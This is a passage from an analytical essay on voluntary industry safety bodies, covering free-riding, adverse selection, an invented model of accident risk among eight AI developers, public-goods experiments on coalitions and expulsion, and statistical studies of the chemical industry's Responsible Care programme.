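Brooks objects that most supposed weakest-link goods are not really weakest-link goods. Hirshleifer's own example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds part of the sea dyke, and the lowest part determines whether everybody floods. Brooks imagines a square island divided between two people, each with a coastline as long as two sides of the square. The more cautious one can build a third length of dyke along the boundary and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. If the neighbour also wants protection, the inner dyke serves both of them, and they build five lengths in total instead of the four needed for a joint dyke. Cooperation would save money, but the cautious inhabitant can stay dry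 without it.

A good test to apply to an industry is whether a careful firm can guard against a careless competitor's failures. The firm may be able to protect its own sales, but it can't protect the public if someone steals a dangerous design from that competitor.

### The shared reputation

Reputation is harder to classify. Fauchart and Cowan, in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, suggest that an industry's reputation increasingly behaves like a weakest-link good. Their view builds on King, Lenox and Barnett's 2002 argument that firms share a reputation commons when observers cannot judge one firm separately from its competitors.

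Penalties can spread from one company to others even without a shared reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* gives the example of toxic waste dumps in the United States. The government couldn't establish which companies had filled them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

A careful firm can try to distinguish itself by publishing its safety record. Lenox doubts that this works, because readers can learn little from one firm's figures when its competitors publish none. Activists may even target the open firm, since it has given them something to examine.

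Barnett and King tested the argument on 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They measured how the share prices of other firms moved in the five days after each of 92 industrial accidents. Before the Bhopal disaster, an average accident took about 0.3% off the value of other firms in the same line of business. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards.

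Members of Responsible Care gained no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. After the programme began, an accident at a member firm did less harm to the rest of the industry, but Barnett and King found no significant further benefit that applied to accidents in general. Non-members therefore shared the benefit when a member had an accident, but didn't provide it when they had one themselves. This fits the finding in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* that chemical firms seemed to take part to maintain an institution that helped the whole industry, not to gain a benefit reserved for members.

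These results concern investors' expectations, which may improve without any plant becoming safer. Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving the public more information about its members, and earlier research had found that members didn't cut pollution any faster than other firms. Something other than the programme may also have calmed investors after 1989, although the time elapsed since Bhopal didn't explain the change.

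A small outsider also seems to matter less for reputation than for theft. Lenox reports that the firms that stayed out of Responsible Care tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and he speculates that their absence would not have greatly concerned outside observers. That seems reasonable, since the public may never have heard of them, but a thief looking for a dangerous design has no reason to prefer a well-known firm.

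### Business that moves outside the rules

A safety body can also make a missing member more dangerous. If members refuse certain orders, or charge more to pay for precautions, some buyers will go to firms outside the rules. Part of the risk that members give up then moves to those firms, similar to the movement of emissions that climate economists call "leakage". An estimate of the body's coverage made before its rules took effect will therefore be too high.

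Ordinary customers will switch to a non-member only if the saving is worth the trouble, and some will stay because they value the members' precautions. But people who want to misuse a product will be looking for a firm that lets them.

In an invented example, 100 people a year try to obtain a harmful service from an industry of eight equally capable firms. A firm that follows the safety body's rules stops 95% of the attempts it receives, and any other firm stops 70%. If no firm joins the body, 30 attempts succeed. If six firms join and the attempts remain evenly spread, about 11 succeed. But if all 100 people learn to go straight to the two outsiders, 30 succeed again, even though three-quarters of the firms follow the rules.

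Misusers can avoid the members' safeguards by going to an outsider only if the outsider's product is good enough to do the harm. If only the six members can make such a product, misusers gain nothing by going elsewhere, and the body's coverage, measured by capability, is already complete. In Varian's model of a single attacker and a single defender, the attacker gives up if its costs are high enough relative to the prize. An attacker with a choice of targets can move on to an easier one, so strong defences at the members may protect only the members.

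### Strict rules, weak checks and the firms they attract

A club's rules influence who is missing from it. Prakash and Potoski classify voluntary clubs by whether they have lenient or stringent standards and weak or strong enforcement. The combinations should roughly produce the following results.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient standards | Many firms join and few change anything | Many firms join and each improves a little |
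| Stringent standards | Firms join for the label, and some shirk | Few firms join and each improves a lot |

Stringent standards with weak enforcement are the most misleading combination, because the published rules look demanding. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2014) compares the rules of more than 400 programmes and also connects shirking with weak monitoring and enforcement.

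Adverse selection can arise when a body doesn't check compliance, because the firms with the worst practices may gain the most from joining. Suppose a body's label is worth 10 to any firm that carries it. Following the rules costs a careful firm 4, because it already does most of what they require, and costs a careless firm 14. If the body can verify compliance, careful firms join and net 6, while careless firms stay out because they would lose 4. If nobody checks, a careless firm can join, ignore the rules and net the full 10.

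When careless firms join, the label loses value for everyone. Suppose the label is worth 10 multiplied by the share of members who comply, and compliance costs each careful firm 4. With six careful firms and two careless ones, the label is worth 7.5, so the careful firms still net 3.5 each and stay. With three careful firms and five careless ones, the label is worth only 3.75, so the careful firms leave and it becomes worthless. Adverse selection can therefore destroy a body, but one with enough careful members can survive some careless ones.

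Barnett and King set out what a label needs to separate good firms from bad ones. Joining must leave poor performers worse off and good performers better off. Somebody credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and customers or other observers must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Responsible Care had no outside certification in its early years, and Lenox reports that it tended to attract the dirtier firms. He adds that even a firm that joins in good faith may become less careful if membership shields it from blame, a problem economists call moral hazard.

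Admitting a careless firm is therefore bad for the label, but it could do more for the public than admitting any other firm, provided that the body can make the firm change.

### Strict rules for six or looser rules for eight

Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe every club as having to attract members while upholding its standards. An invented example shows how much breadth is worth. Eight AI developers each have a 3% chance of a serious accident in any year if they follow no common rules, and a 0.5% chance if they follow a strict rule. The accidents are equally bad, and the risks are independent. With *m* firms following the rule, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

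$$1 - 0.995^m \times 0.97^{8-m}$$

| Firms under the strict rule | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 81% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 60% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 48% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 33% |

With six members, the two outsiders account for about two-thirds of the remaining risk. Recruiting both would cut the annual chance of an accident by more than half.

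Suppose two of the eight firms refuse the strict rule, but all eight would accept a looser one. The looser rule leaves the industry with less total risk if it holds each firm's annual risk below about 1.1%, more than twice the level under the strict rule. If each firm's risk were 1%, the industry's would be 7.7%. At 1.5% it would be 11.4%, and the strict rule for six firms would be the better choice.

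The strict rule covers three-quarters of the firms, so the looser rule has to reduce each firm's risk by roughly three-quarters as much or more. If the strict rule attracted only three of the eight firms, the looser rule would need to reduce risk only three-eighths as much, which means keeping each firm's risk below about 2.1%.

The shortcut assumes that the firms are alike, but the holdouts may well be riskier than average because they have the most to change. If the two holdouts each have a 6% annual chance of an accident, the strict rule for six firms leaves the industry with an annual risk of 14.3%. A looser rule that all eight firms follow would be safer if it kept each firm's risk below 1.9%. Displacement of dangerous business from members to outsiders has the same effect. If it raised the outsiders' risk from 3% to about 10% each, the industry's risk would return to 21.6%, the same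 as without the safety body.

The table also assumes that firms fail independently. If both outsiders used the same faulty component and could fail only together, they would add less to the chance of at least one accident than the table implies. A rulebook that all eight firms follow might also contain a mistake that all eight copy. The 1.1% figure is not a guide to any real industry.

### Starting small or starting broad

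Supporters of a small, strict body can reply that membership can grow. A few careful firms can show that the rule is workable, build a label that means something, and recruit the others later. They can also tighten the rules without first persuading their most reluctant competitors.

Suppose a strict body starts with three of the same eight developers and gains one a year until it has all eight. The chance of at least one accident over six years is 46%, compared with 52% for a broad body that holds all eight to a 1.5% annual risk each from the start, though the strict body's cumulative risk is higher for the first four years. If the strict body stays at three members, its six-year risk is 63%.

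A broad body can also improve. If each firm's risk starts at 1.5% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a year, reaching the strict standard in the sixth year, the chance of an accident over the period is 38%. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether it is easier to recruit outsiders to a strict body or to tighten a loose one.

Expanding membership looks difficult. In the model of stable coalitions, outsiders had no reason to join the group of three, so attracting more members would take some further benefit or pressure. Even large benefits may not be enough. Coglianese and Nash found that among voluntary programmes run by government, those offering the most significant regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to the programmes' design. An agency that offers large benefits may also set strict entry requirements. If so, the finding doesn't show that rewards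 deter firms.

A broad body gives reluctant firms a vote. If changing the rules takes three-quarters of the members, any three of the eight can block a stricter standard. The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing on a timetable for tightening the standard before anyone joins, although some firms might then refuse to sign.

In some cases, the type of danger determines whether a safety body needs every firm to take part. If a thief can choose among eight firms that hold the same design, strict security at six still leaves two easy targets, so a moderate standard at all eight is better. For research that everyone can use, a few capable laboratories may be enough. An industry could ask every firm to meet a minimum security standard and leave the joint research to the firms that want to do it.

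## Laboratory experiments on joining, excluding and free-riding

Economists study free-riding in the laboratory with the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common account. Every unit in the account pays a return to all the players, including those who put in nothing. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, write the earnings of player *i* as

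$$\pi_i = w - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

where *w* is the money each player starts with, *g* is a player's contribution, and *a* is what each of the *n* players receives for every unit in the account. Because *a* is less than 1, contributing always costs the contributor money. Because *na* is more than 1, the group still gains. With four players, *w* = 20 and *a* = 0.4, everyone earns 32 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody does, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute earns 44 and leaves them with 24.

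Players who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) report in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* that real players typically start by contributing a little over half of their money and give less in later rounds. Experimenters can add a body with membership rules and test whether it stays as small as models of stable coalitions predict.

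### Refusing to start without everyone

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl put subjects in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds and let them set up an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join. The volunteers then learned how many others had volunteered and voted on whether to form the organisation, which a single "no" vote prevented. If it formed, each member's 20 points went into the account automatically, while outsiders chose how much to contribute. Members shared a running cost of 2 points.

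In one treatment *a* was 0.4, so at least three players had to join for members to earn more than the 20 points they would each get if nobody contributed. With three members, each would earn 23.3 points and the outsider would earn 44. In the other treatment *a* was 0.65, and two members were enough.

Subjects seldom settled for the small organisation. With *a* = 0.4, exactly three players volunteered on 65 occasions and formed an organisation in only 23% of them. When all four volunteered, they formed one 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 had all four players. With the higher return, 90 of 132 had all four. Because one dissenter could block an organisation, individual players voted yes more often than organisations formed. If three volunteers voted independently, a 23% success rate would mean that each voted yes about 61% of the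 time.

The threat behind a minimum participation clause isn't credible among payoff-maximising firms, but these subjects carried out a similar threat often enough to make staying out risky.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness, since many people dislike earning less than someone who contributed nothing. Self-interest could also explain them. The same four people met for 20 rounds, so a refusal could teach the holdout to join next time. Players also gave up little by refusing. In rounds without an organisation, players in the low-return treatment still contributed 4.2 points on average, which would earn each of them about 22.5, less than a point below the guaranteed earnings of a member of a three-player organisation. With the higher return, average voluntary contributions of 8.5 would earn each player about 33.6, more than the 25 that two members could guarantee themselves.

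The refusals also left many groups without an organisation. One existed in 43% of rounds in the low-return treatment and 60% in the high-return treatment. Even so, the option to form one raised average contributions in the low-return treatment to 10.6 points, from 5.0 in the plain game. In the high-return treatment, contributions averaged 14.1 points with the option and 12.4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When an organisation failed to form in that treatment, players gave an average of 8.5 points, less than the 12.4 given by players who never had the option, though the groups that failed to form one may have been less cooperative to begin with.

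### Coalitions that start with whoever joins

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, removed the volunteers' power to cancel the coalition. In their experiment, 500 students in Magdeburg played ten paid rounds in groups of ten, with 100 students in each of five treatments. Each unit contributed was worth 10 to every player, and contributing *q* units cost the contributor *q*², so each extra unit cost more than the one before. A selfish player would contribute 5 units, but the group would do best if everyone contributed 50.

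In three treatments, players decided whether to join a coalition, and the coalition went ahead with whoever had joined. Under the strict rule, members had to contribute the amount that was best for them as a group. The half-strict rule required half as much from a coalition of the same size. Under the third rule, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and all members had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed. The last treatment also used the third rule but made all ten players members. The predictions below come from the paper's formulas, which assume that players maximise their own earnings.

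| Rule | Members predicted | Members observed | Average contribution predicted | Average contribution observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | none | none | 5 | 12.3 |
| Strict rule | 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 12.1 |
| Half-strict rule | 6 | 3.2 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Members propose the minimum | 3 | 5.1 | 8 | 14.8 |
| All ten inside, propose the minimum | 10 | 10 | 50 | 22.1 |

The strict coalition attracted about as many members as the theory predicts. On average, players contributed no more than they did without a coalition, although the strict coalition did somewhat better than the plain game in the last five rounds. Unlike members in the groups of four, these members couldn't refuse to start, so staying outside was safe. The groups were also larger and the payoffs different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote.

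The half-strict rule shows the risk of relaxing requirements to attract more members. In theory, halving the requirement should have doubled the membership, but it attracted no extra members and provision of the public good fell. The calculation that favoured a looser rule for all eight firms over a strict rule for six depended on the other two joining under the looser rule.

Letting members propose the minimum worked better, and coalitions grew to about five members. Members risked little by proposing a high minimum, because any lower proposal overrode it and they could see how many had joined before committing themselves. However, larger coalitions chose minimums further below what would have been best for their members, and players were less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum. Members who set the terms themselves therefore did accept weaker requirements in exchange for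 wider membership.

Compulsory membership did better still, though its result of 22.1 was less than half the best level. Some groups gradually reached 50, while in others some players kept proposing low minimums. In their 2014 article *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, the same economists conclude that voluntary coalitions are less effective than forced participation, largely in line with the pessimistic theories.

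*Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority as rules for setting coalition members' commitments. The voting rule affected how many joined and how much they committed to, but made no significant difference to total welfare.

An explicit participation requirement is a more direct remedy. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, predict that payoff-maximising players who vote on a requirement before deciding whether to join will choose an efficient one. Gerber and her co-authors tested three versions in the laboratory. The first required everybody to join, and the second required only a smaller group. The third asked for everybody but accepted a smaller group if that failed, which is close to the position of firms that can waive their own participation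 requirement.

Weaker membership requirements did not get more bodies started, and the bodies that required everyone to join were the most effective once formed. That favours requiring full membership, as long as no firm's costs are high enough to make it use its veto.

### Voting members out

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman tested expulsion with 128 students at Brown University, in groups of 16 playing 15 periods. Each player started a period with 10 experimental dollars, and *a* was 0.2. After every period but the last, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half of the current members voted against a player, that player spent the remaining periods in a second group, starting each period with half as much money and no longer able to vote. Each successful vote cost the voter about one US cent.

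Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of players' money in the first period to 8% in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion, they started at 83% and reached almost 98% by period 12. Newcomers who had expulsion from the start gave 87% in their first period and between 90% and 94% for most of the game, so practice doesn't explain the difference. When these newcomers played a second time, every remaining member contributed everything in periods 10 to 13.

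Few expulsions were needed. Newcomers expelled an average of 2.25 players out of 16, and 1.25 when they played again. Votes that fell short of half served as warnings, and players who received more of them raised their contributions more in the next period. Average earnings were higher with expulsion than without it, even counting the expelled players, who earned far less than the rest.

Purely selfish players would never have voted anyone out. Most of those expelled had been contributing something, about 6 dollars on average, and each remaining member lost the 1.20 dollars a period that those contributions would have brought in. As with the refusals to start a small organisation, people were willing to pay to punish free-riders, and the other players evidently expected this.

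Cooperation depended on the threat of expulsion, though. Contributions dropped sharply in the last period, when nobody could be expelled any more. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that relying on the threat had kept members from learning to trust one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a follow-up that allowed a single expulsion vote, after round 5 of 15. In one version players could also vote on punishment after round 10, and the prospect of this vote raised contributions in the rounds before it.

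Expulsion worked here partly because expelled players lost access to the common account, whereas a safety body can't stop an expelled firm from benefiting from a safer industry. An expelled firm can also still harm the group, which an expelled student could not.

### Choosing between two groups

Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment conducted with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach and first published in *Science* in 2006. They divided 84 participants into populations of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each participant chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members contributed up to 20 units to their own group's account. Members of the group with sanctions could then reward or punish one another, and a punishment that cost the punisher 1 unit took 3 from its target.

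Only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round. They contributed more than the others, 12.7 units against 7.3, but spent so much on punishment that they earned less. About 13% of all participants contributed heavily and punished those who didn't. From the fifth round, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them, and participants switched to the group with sanctions. By the last round, 93% had chosen it. Over the whole experiment, contributions averaged 18.3 units with sanctions and 2.9 without.

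Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants. Before collecting data, they set three conditions for a successful replication: most participants must end up under sanctions, and those participants must contribute more and earn more than those outside. Five laboratories met all three. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw those under sanctions did not earn significantly more than those outside. The initial reluctance replicated poorly, since 53% to 69% of participants chose sanctions in the first round, depending on the laboratory. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution that the prices of reward and punishment were rather arbitrary and that people elsewhere in the world might behave differently.

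The movement towards sanctions is a fairly solid finding, but it concerns a club good. Each group kept the proceeds of its own account, so outsiders got nothing from the members' contributions. Kosfeld and colleagues object that such experiments rule out free-riding on other people's membership. That kind of free-riding is the main difficulty for a safety body, so the result applies better to shared threat reports, which can be restricted to members, than to a lower risk of disaster, which also benefits outsiders.

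Two further experiments in Gürerk's thesis concern how to run such a group. In one, punishment alone worked as well as punishment and reward together. With reward alone, contributions started fairly high and then declined, because players mostly rewarded those who were already contributing. These rewards were payments between members, so the decline isn't evidence against using a label or some other benefit of membership. In the other experiment, players who had seen the results of earlier sessions were more willing to join the group with punishment, and they reached full cooperation sooner and with less punishment. A new safety body might recruit more easily if it can show prospective members how an earlier one fared.

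### From students to rival firms

The students in these experiments were not competitors, so one who stayed outside benefited from the others' contributions but couldn't also undercut them and win their customers. The risk of being undercut would give firms a stronger reason than students have to refuse a body that leaves a rival outside. But managers who answer to shareholders may be less willing than students to give up a profitable arrangement because it is unfair.

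The stakes were also small. Subjects earned about €24 for two hours in the experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, about $25 at Brown and about €11 in Magdeburg. A student can express annoyance at a free-rider for a few cents, but a company that votes to expel a competitor may lose a customer or face a lawsuit.

Shirking was also nearly impossible to hide. In the main treatments of Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, members' contributions were automatic. In another version, members could hold money back but were always penalized for it, and subjects learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. At Brown, everyone saw every contribution, and groups expelled only their lowest or second-lowest contributors. A safety body has to rely on inspections and members' reports, so it could easily expel the firm that reports its accidents most honestly and keep one that conceals them.

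Finally, players could only accept or refuse the bodies that the experimenters offered. Real firms that dislike a strict body can found a looser one and invite others to join, and antitrust law may limit what the strict body can do to keep its members or exclude outsiders. An experiment could let players found rival bodies, but reproducing the legal risk would be much harder.

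## Statistical studies of voluntary industry programmes

Companies choose whether to join a safety body rather than being assigned at random, so comparisons of members with outsiders suffer from selection bias. A firm with old plants may join because it expects safety problems, and then have more accidents than outsiders even if the programme helps it. A firm that was about to modernise may join because the rules will cost it little, and a researcher may then credit the programme with improvements the firm would have made anyway.

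Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is a good case to study because the US government has collected yearly reports of toxic emissions from factories since 1987. Researchers can use these reports to compare members with non-members.

### A code that came with the trade association

Chemical producers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries by 2000. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified its version in October 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the collapse in public trust behind this decision. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the Bhopal disaster was the most prominent cause. Only people who lived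 within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

A company that rejected the codes had to give up the trade association's other services too. The codes specified more than a hundred management practices but not the results firms had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions without specifying their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

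Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems as a weakness of the programme.

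The programme might still have worked without expulsions. Chief executives met regularly and could embarrass firms that lagged behind, managers might come to accept the codes as normal practice, and firms could learn cheaper ways of cutting pollution from one another. But membership could also protect a careless firm at little cost, because after an accident the firm could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was true.

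### Which firms joined

King and Lenox collected data on about 1,500 chemical firms and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The 130 firms that took part in Responsible Care in 1990 made up less than a tenth of the firms but owned about a third of the plants. The association's members produced most of the industry's output.

To find out whether the dirtier firms joined, King and Lenox needed a fair measure of dirtiness. A large plant releases more than a small one, and a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They calculated

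$$E_{it}=\sum_c w_c\,e_{cit} \qquad\text{and}\qquad RE_{it}=E_{it}-E^*_{it}$$

where *e* is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that plant *i* released in year *t*, and *w* is a weight for its toxicity. The weights come from the legal thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. *E*\* is the amount expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business that year. A plant with a positive *RE*, after King and Lenox put the figures on a standard scale, was dirtier than comparable plants.

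Members were larger than non-members, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. They also operated in dirtier parts of the industry and had dirtier plants than comparable firms. All five relationships were statistically significant, but they differed in strength. On King and Lenox's estimates, a firm with an average chance of membership (about 9%) would have a chance of about 12% if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier. The chance would be about 20% if the firm were one standard deviation larger, or if its lines of business were one standard deviation dirtier.

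Adverse selection into Responsible Care was therefore real but moderate, and the programme may not have caused it. Most firms that were members in 1990 had joined the association before it had any codes, so its membership may have been dirtier than average from the start. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990, or that clean firms left during the programme's first seven years to protect their names, as can happen in theory when a label is lax.

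### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox next used two methods to compare how quickly members and outsiders improved between 1990 and 1996. The simpler method compares members with outsiders of similar size, focus and starting emissions. The other, a fixed-effects model, compares each firm or plant with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent characteristic that researchers can't observe. Negative numbers in the table mean that members' relative emissions improved more slowly than outsiders'.

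| Comparison | Effect of membership on yearly improvement | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, members against outsiders | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Firms, each against itself | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Plants, members against outsiders | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Plants, each against itself | −0.009 | 0.021 |

Researchers normally treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The simple comparisons meet this threshold, but the fixed-effects ones don't. It is therefore fairly clear that members improved more slowly, but much less clear that membership slowed them down. King and Lenox call the evidence for such an effect weak, and are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

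The fixed-effects model also has a weakness here, because it estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

King and Lenox also looked at whether firms began to improve faster once the programme existed. Their figures allow a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the outsiders' change from the members' change:

effect = (members after − members before) − (outsiders after − outsiders before)

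After 1990, the yearly rate at which outsiders cut their total emissions rose by 10.8 percentage points. The members' rate rose by only 1.7 points, so the estimated effect of the programme is −9.1 points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which is hard to judge from the three years of data before it began.

The calculation also assumes that Responsible Care had no effect on non-members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have helped them more than members, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to them. If so, the calculation counts a benefit of the programme as a failure. On pollution, at least, non-members in the early 1990s were not idle free riders, since they were improving faster than members.

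### Looking for a reason to join that doesn't affect pollution

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their research on Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that nobody can know the direction of selection bias in advance. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it was if firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted advice, but better if they joined because they were going to clean up anyway.

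Their remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Companies join Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution happens at individual plants, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use the circumstances of a company's other plants as the instrument. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow becomes more likely to join, and its membership would include a plant in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. Any link between the pressure in New Jersey and pollution in Louisiana should then come from the programme.

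The argument fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that such transfers between plants are unimportant. They also use a separate set of instruments, including whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Statistical tests can show that instruments are inconsistent with one another, but they can't prove that any is valid.

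*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version, covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant's progress back by between three and four years.

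This effect is large, but it is sensitive to the data and method. The early draft, which used fewer plants, found no statistically significant effect on average pollution per employee, while the published article reports a 15.1% increase. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution. A plausible reason for an increase is that firms relied on the programme's good name instead of cleaning up.

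### Accidents point the other way

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result when they studied safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data on 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years. It counted accidents that employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, because they killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

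*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation of research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives raw rates of 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. But members' plants differed from the rest in ways that affect safety, so the comparison is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument is the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law makes plants install strict controls on these substances. A firm that mostly emits them has to cut its pollution anyway, so it can join Responsible Care for the publicity at little extra cost. The researchers argue that the share doesn't otherwise affect accidents, because an incinerator that cleans exhaust gas doesn't prevent falls or excess pressure in a tank, and separate agencies regulate pollution and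 accidents. Firms that emit mostly hazardous air pollutants might still run processes with unusual accident risks. The researchers adjust for how polluting each plant and its line of business are, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

The resulting estimates for member plants, in accidents a year per 100 plants, are as follows.

| Kind of accident | Without membership | With membership | Difference |
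|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process accidents, or ones linked to breaches of the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

On this estimate, membership cut accidents by 69%. The estimates for all accidents and for process accidents are significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant even at 10%.

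The column for plants without membership gives another reason for caution. Its estimated rate is 6.70 for process and code-related accidents but only 4.31 for all accidents, which is impossible for any real set of plants because the first group is a subset of the second. The inconsistency could arise because the researchers estimated each row separately, but it shows that the method gives only a rough estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

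Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried propensity score matching, which compares each member plant with outsiders that had a similar estimated chance of belonging. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Member plants had about 126 accidents in the sample. Without Responsible Care, they would have had about 237 more according to the main method, or about 52 more according to matching. Matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, so it would understate the benefit if members were also more dangerous in ways that nobody recorded, as the main model suggests.

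Both methods indicate that the programme prevented accidents, and even the smaller effect would be worthwhile. The evidence doesn't support treating 69% as a settled measurement.

### Why safety and pollution can differ

Members may have had better reasons to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and that management attention can improve safety considerably without much new equipment. A chief executive who has to sign a yearly report and face other chief executives at regional meetings may start asking about safety. Workers will usually cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting toxic emissions, by contrast, often means redesigning a process or buying equipment to treat the waste. Several of the chemicals on the government's list were also unregulated, so a firm that released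 less of them might save nothing.

In terms of the eight-firm model, rewards and penalties probably have to cover only a small part of the cost of preventing accidents, but a large part of the cost of cutting emissions. A programme without expulsions may be enough to remind managers to prevent accidents, which is already in their interest, but too weak to make them cut emissions against their interest.

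The emissions inventory used to measure outcomes leaves out plants with fewer than ten employees and those that handle less than a threshold amount of the listed chemicals. Companies report their own emissions, so an honest firm can look worse than a careless one. The inventory doesn't record how much a plant produces, so researchers usually use the number of employees instead. A plant that replaces workers with machines will then appear to pollute more intensively, even if it emits no more per ton of product.

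Plants report how their output changed from the previous year, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found this figure unreliable. A plant whose production fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The toxicity weights are also uncertain. King and Lenox's weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer set that the US Environmental Protection Agency was developing, although their findings held when they used a third set.

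Emissions also have little to do with several of the programme's codes, such as those on emergency planning, transport and advice to customers, so members may have improved in those areas without it showing in the inventory. The accident records are a closer measure of what the public feared after Bhopal. But the sample included only 304 reportable accidents, most of them not fatal, so it can't show whether the programme made a disaster on that scale less likely.

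### Who gained from the programme

Lenox's 2006 finding that the programme helped the whole industry is surprising, because researchers who studied pollution found that the programme didn't make its members any cleaner. Barnett and King offer an explanation in their share-price study.

The company responsible for an accident lost about 1% of its market value on average, and a death cost it a further 2.6%. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the trade association reduced the value of other chemical firms by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. After the programme began, the effect of a member's accident on the industry improved by about 1.1 percentage points, which more than offset this difference.

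Barnett and King credit this shift to information that reached the public in several ways. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and it improved its emergency centre so experts could respond quickly to a spill. Investors and neighbours who already knew what a plant did learned less from an accident there, and had less reason to think worse of its competitors.

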